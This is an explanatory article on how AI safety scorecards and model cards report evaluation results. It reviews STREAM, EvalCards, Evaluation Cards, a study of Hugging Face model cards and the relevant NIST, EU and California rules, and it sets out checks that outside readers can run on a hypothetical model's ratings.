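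The item on safeguards prevents a common misreading. If a developer publishes results only for the model with its safeguards on, the model looks less dangerous than it would be after a successful jailbreak. Details of the test also affect how to read a score. For its o3 model, OpenAI turned ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice benchmark about laboratory protocols, into open-ended questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but o3's score can't be compared directly with scores on the original.

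Some details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving these to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and including that body's statement in the report. For a row marked "tested but not disclosed", such a statement is much better evidence than the developer's own claim.

McCaslin and colleagues make clear that STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation, so a perfect report can describe a poor test. Its first version is also limited to chemical and biological benchmarks, although they think extending it to areas such as cybersecurity would be fairly easy. The bigger limitation for a scorecard is that the checklist applies only to tests that somebody ran. A developer could follow the checklist fully for biological misuse without mentioning that it had not tested for manipulation.

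### EvalCards and the empty safety row

A fixed form with a row for safety makes that kind of omission visible. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on problems with evaluation reports and designed a short card in response. The card lists the languages and types of input tested, the results for capabilities and safety, and any third-party risk assessment. They then tried to fill it in for three models using public documents.

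| Model | Capability benchmarks on the card | What the documents contained about safety |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B Instruct | 9 | One average score, 80.6, for six datasets |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 11 | No safety evaluations |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 13 | A mention of an internal safety review, without its findings |

None of the three cards has a third-party risk assessment. The OLMo documents give the average for the six datasets but not the separate scores, so a reader cannot check whether any of those scores is bad.

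The Qwen3 card lists results for mathematics, coding and reasoning above a safety row in which every cell is "N.A". This means that Dhar and colleagues found no safety test in the documents they examined, though Alibaba, the model's developer, may still have tested it for safety. Qwen3-4B-Base is a base model, which has not had the training that turns a model into a chatbot, so some tests of refusal would make little sense for it. But a buyer cannot tell from the card whether this is why the row has no results.

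The label "N.A" is part of the problem. Dhar and colleagues use it for information that was not publicly available, but many readers will take it to mean "not applicable". On the Gemini card, it marks a safety review whose findings Google did not publish. A scorecard that gave the reason for each gap would at least include a note that Google had described a review.

The cards also don't show when the method behind a score is unknown. They have one column for results from zero-shot prompting, in which the model gets no worked examples, and another for results from other methods. When Dhar and colleagues could not find out which method a developer had used, they put the score in the column for other methods. The paper explains this, but someone who saw only the card would think the method was known. A third column, "method not stated", would have prevented this.

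Dhar and colleagues add a way to dispute a result, which most scorecards lack. They want each report to link to a form for challenges, name the team that handles them, and give a deadline for a response. M's card should have this too, since an outside researcher may well find a fault in the oversight test before the developer does.

### When complete paperwork looks like good testing

A separate project with a similar name, Evaluation Cards, collects existing results on a public website. It combines about 102,000 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026, *EVALUATION CARDS*). For each result, the website shows whether outsiders have the settings needed to repeat the test, how well the benchmark is documented, who reported the score, and whether other reports disagree.

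In June 2026, at least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, usually the maximum answer length or the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only the developer or only outsiders had reported results. This is a good reason to include the "tester" column on M's card, because a reader who sees a single score cannot tell whether anyone else would get it.

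When several organizations reported the same metric for the same model, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. For example, GPT-5's score on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9% across three organizations. Some of the 94 differences may not be real, because the software that matches differently named benchmarks was right only 77.4% of the time in a check and may sometimes have compared two different tests.

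Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues warn that developers could use their cards for "safetywashing", which here means presenting complete documentation as evidence of a rigorous evaluation. They give no letter grades or pass marks to make this harder, but admit that they cannot fully prevent people from misreading the cards this way.

A benchmark's completeness score depends heavily on whether the benchmark is in a database of automatically written descriptions, which the website uses to fill in many of the form's 28 fields. The database covers only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, and the median benchmark scores 10.7%, equivalent to three fields. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description have a completeness score of 93% and the others 11%. This difference has little to do with how carefully anyone tested GPT-5.

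A scorecard's coverage has the same weakness. If M's developer ran a 20-question manipulation test written in an afternoon, coverage would rise to six out of six. The strength-of-evidence column is meant to make such weak tests visible, and a publisher who advertises full coverage should also say how many of the results are strong. For M, that number is currently two of six.

### Model cards and the people who build on a model

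A model card is the document that developers usually publish with a model. Many companies rely on it when they adapt an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Of these models, 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had what the paper calls safety-specific fields, but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy.

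The 75.2% is probably too high, since it appears to come from a keyword search. One of the keywords, "capabilities", counts toward both of the most common categories, information security and weapons of mass destruction, so praise for a model's coding capabilities could count as coverage of both. The search also doesn't distinguish test results from vague warnings. Chae and colleagues complain that many safety sections contain only statements such as "may generate harmful content", without the tests or conditions behind them.

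More popular models did not have noticeably more thorough cards. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how often the cards used the keywords, while cards from the same developer tended to resemble each other. A company that picks a model because it is popular therefore can't assume that somebody has checked the documentation.

Developers often train open-weight models on text written by other models, and the trained models may pick up the refusal habits or blind spots of those source models. Chae and colleagues argue that cards should disclose the source models, and propose a "safety card" that lists them along with known failures. The card has a space for anything "Not evaluated or insufficiently tested" and boxes for known unknowns, such as misuse over long periods or safety in untested languages.

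This is a clear improvement on a vague warning, but some blanks on the form are still ambiguous. Developers tick a box if the model "resists role-play jailbreaks", for example, so an empty box could mean that the model failed or that nobody tested it. Another line, on whether the model leaks its standing instructions, has the options "Resistant", "Vulnerable" and "Not tested". Every line should offer those three options. The form also makes benchmark results optional, which may suit a record of where a model came from, but a scorecard would have nothing to rate if they were left out.

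Chae and colleagues consider the objection that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform anyone. They reply that model cards are for technically capable readers, which is a fair answer for model cards. But a public scorecard is also for readers without technical knowledge, so its headline has to make sense without the table below it.

### What official rules require

The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, covers unmeasured risks in Measure 1.1. Organizations choose ways to measure the risks they have identified, starting with the most significant. Risks and characteristics that "will not – or cannot – be measured" must be "properly documented". "Will not" matches the label "not tested", and "cannot" matches "no valid test exists". But NIST doesn't require anyone to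 publish the documentation, so a company could follow Measure 1.1 without telling its customers about the gaps.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must give information about a model to companies that plan to build it into their own products. Chae and colleagues explain that developers can meet this duty by following the EU's Code of Practice, which includes a Model Documentation Form. The form covers subjects such as training data, capabilities, limitations and intended uses. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose a "systemic risk", which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them and test them against attacks, and developers who follow the Code send a safety report to the EU's AI Office.

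California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish their procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model above the compute threshold, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators were involved. Chae and colleagues note that few known models exceed this threshold and that those are closed, so the law doesn't cover most open-weight models.

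Neither the Code nor SB 53 requires a public table with a row for every dimension, tested or not. A publisher who wants to include one can cite Measure 1.1 to justify it.

### Six checks for an outside reader

Readers can do most of these checks with only the printed scores and a calculator. If a publisher prints an overall rating without the component ratings, outsiders cannot check it, so readers should treat it as an unsupported claim.

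| Check | Result for M | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Recompute the rating | The lowest score is 40, so Red is correct | The printed rule and scores give a different rating |
| Vary the weights | Red stays, because the rule has no weights | A modest change reverses a rating or ranking, and the card doesn't mention it |
| Replace each gap with its worst value | Red stays, and the average falls from 78 to 65 | A good rating turns into a bad one |
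| Remove one dimension at a time | Red stays unless human oversight goes | The rating depends on a row with weak evidence |
| Compare the dimensions with the previous edition | No earlier card exists | A dimension with a bad result has disappeared |
| Look for old results | All five results are for version 2.1 | A row's version differs from the one in the headline |

M's card passes the checks, but a card that rated M Green on its average of 78 would fail several of them. Scoring the untested dimension as zero would change the rating to Amber. Removing harmful-content refusal would also change it to Amber, since the other four scores average 73.75. Removing any other tested dimension would leave the average at 75 or above. The Green rating would therefore depend on the 95 for refusal, which the developer measured itself and published without a margin of error.

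Under the worst-component rule, M's actual rating also depends on a single row, so the evidence for that row needs to be strong. The Red is well supported because an outside lab measured the 40 and gave a margin of error. If the evidence were weak, the reader should ask for a retest before relying on the rating or dismissing it.

If a dimension has no valid test, the reader should calculate the overall rating twice, once with the worst possible score for that dimension and once without the dimension. The reader should also look separately at how the publisher judged it.

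Comparing editions takes more care, because a dimension can disappear by being merged into another. The publisher might merge human oversight into a broader row called "reliability", where good accuracy scores would hide the 40. If next year's card left out both human oversight and manipulation, M would be Green with full coverage, even if its developer had changed nothing. Readers should also compare the colour boundaries and test names. A publisher may have good reasons for any of these changes, but it should print them along with the rating under the old list of dimensions.

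Old results are easiest to spot when each row gives a version and a date. A test that finished before the current version existed cannot have covered it. Other signs are a score identical to the previous version's and wording such as "we expect similar performance". The reader should also check whether the safety results for an adapted open-weight model came from testing the original. The safety card proposed by Chae and colleagues carries a warning that its results apply only to one specific release, and that anyone who retrains the model must test it again. If an adapted model comes with the original's ratings and no new tests, its rows should be marked "out of date", however good those ratings were.
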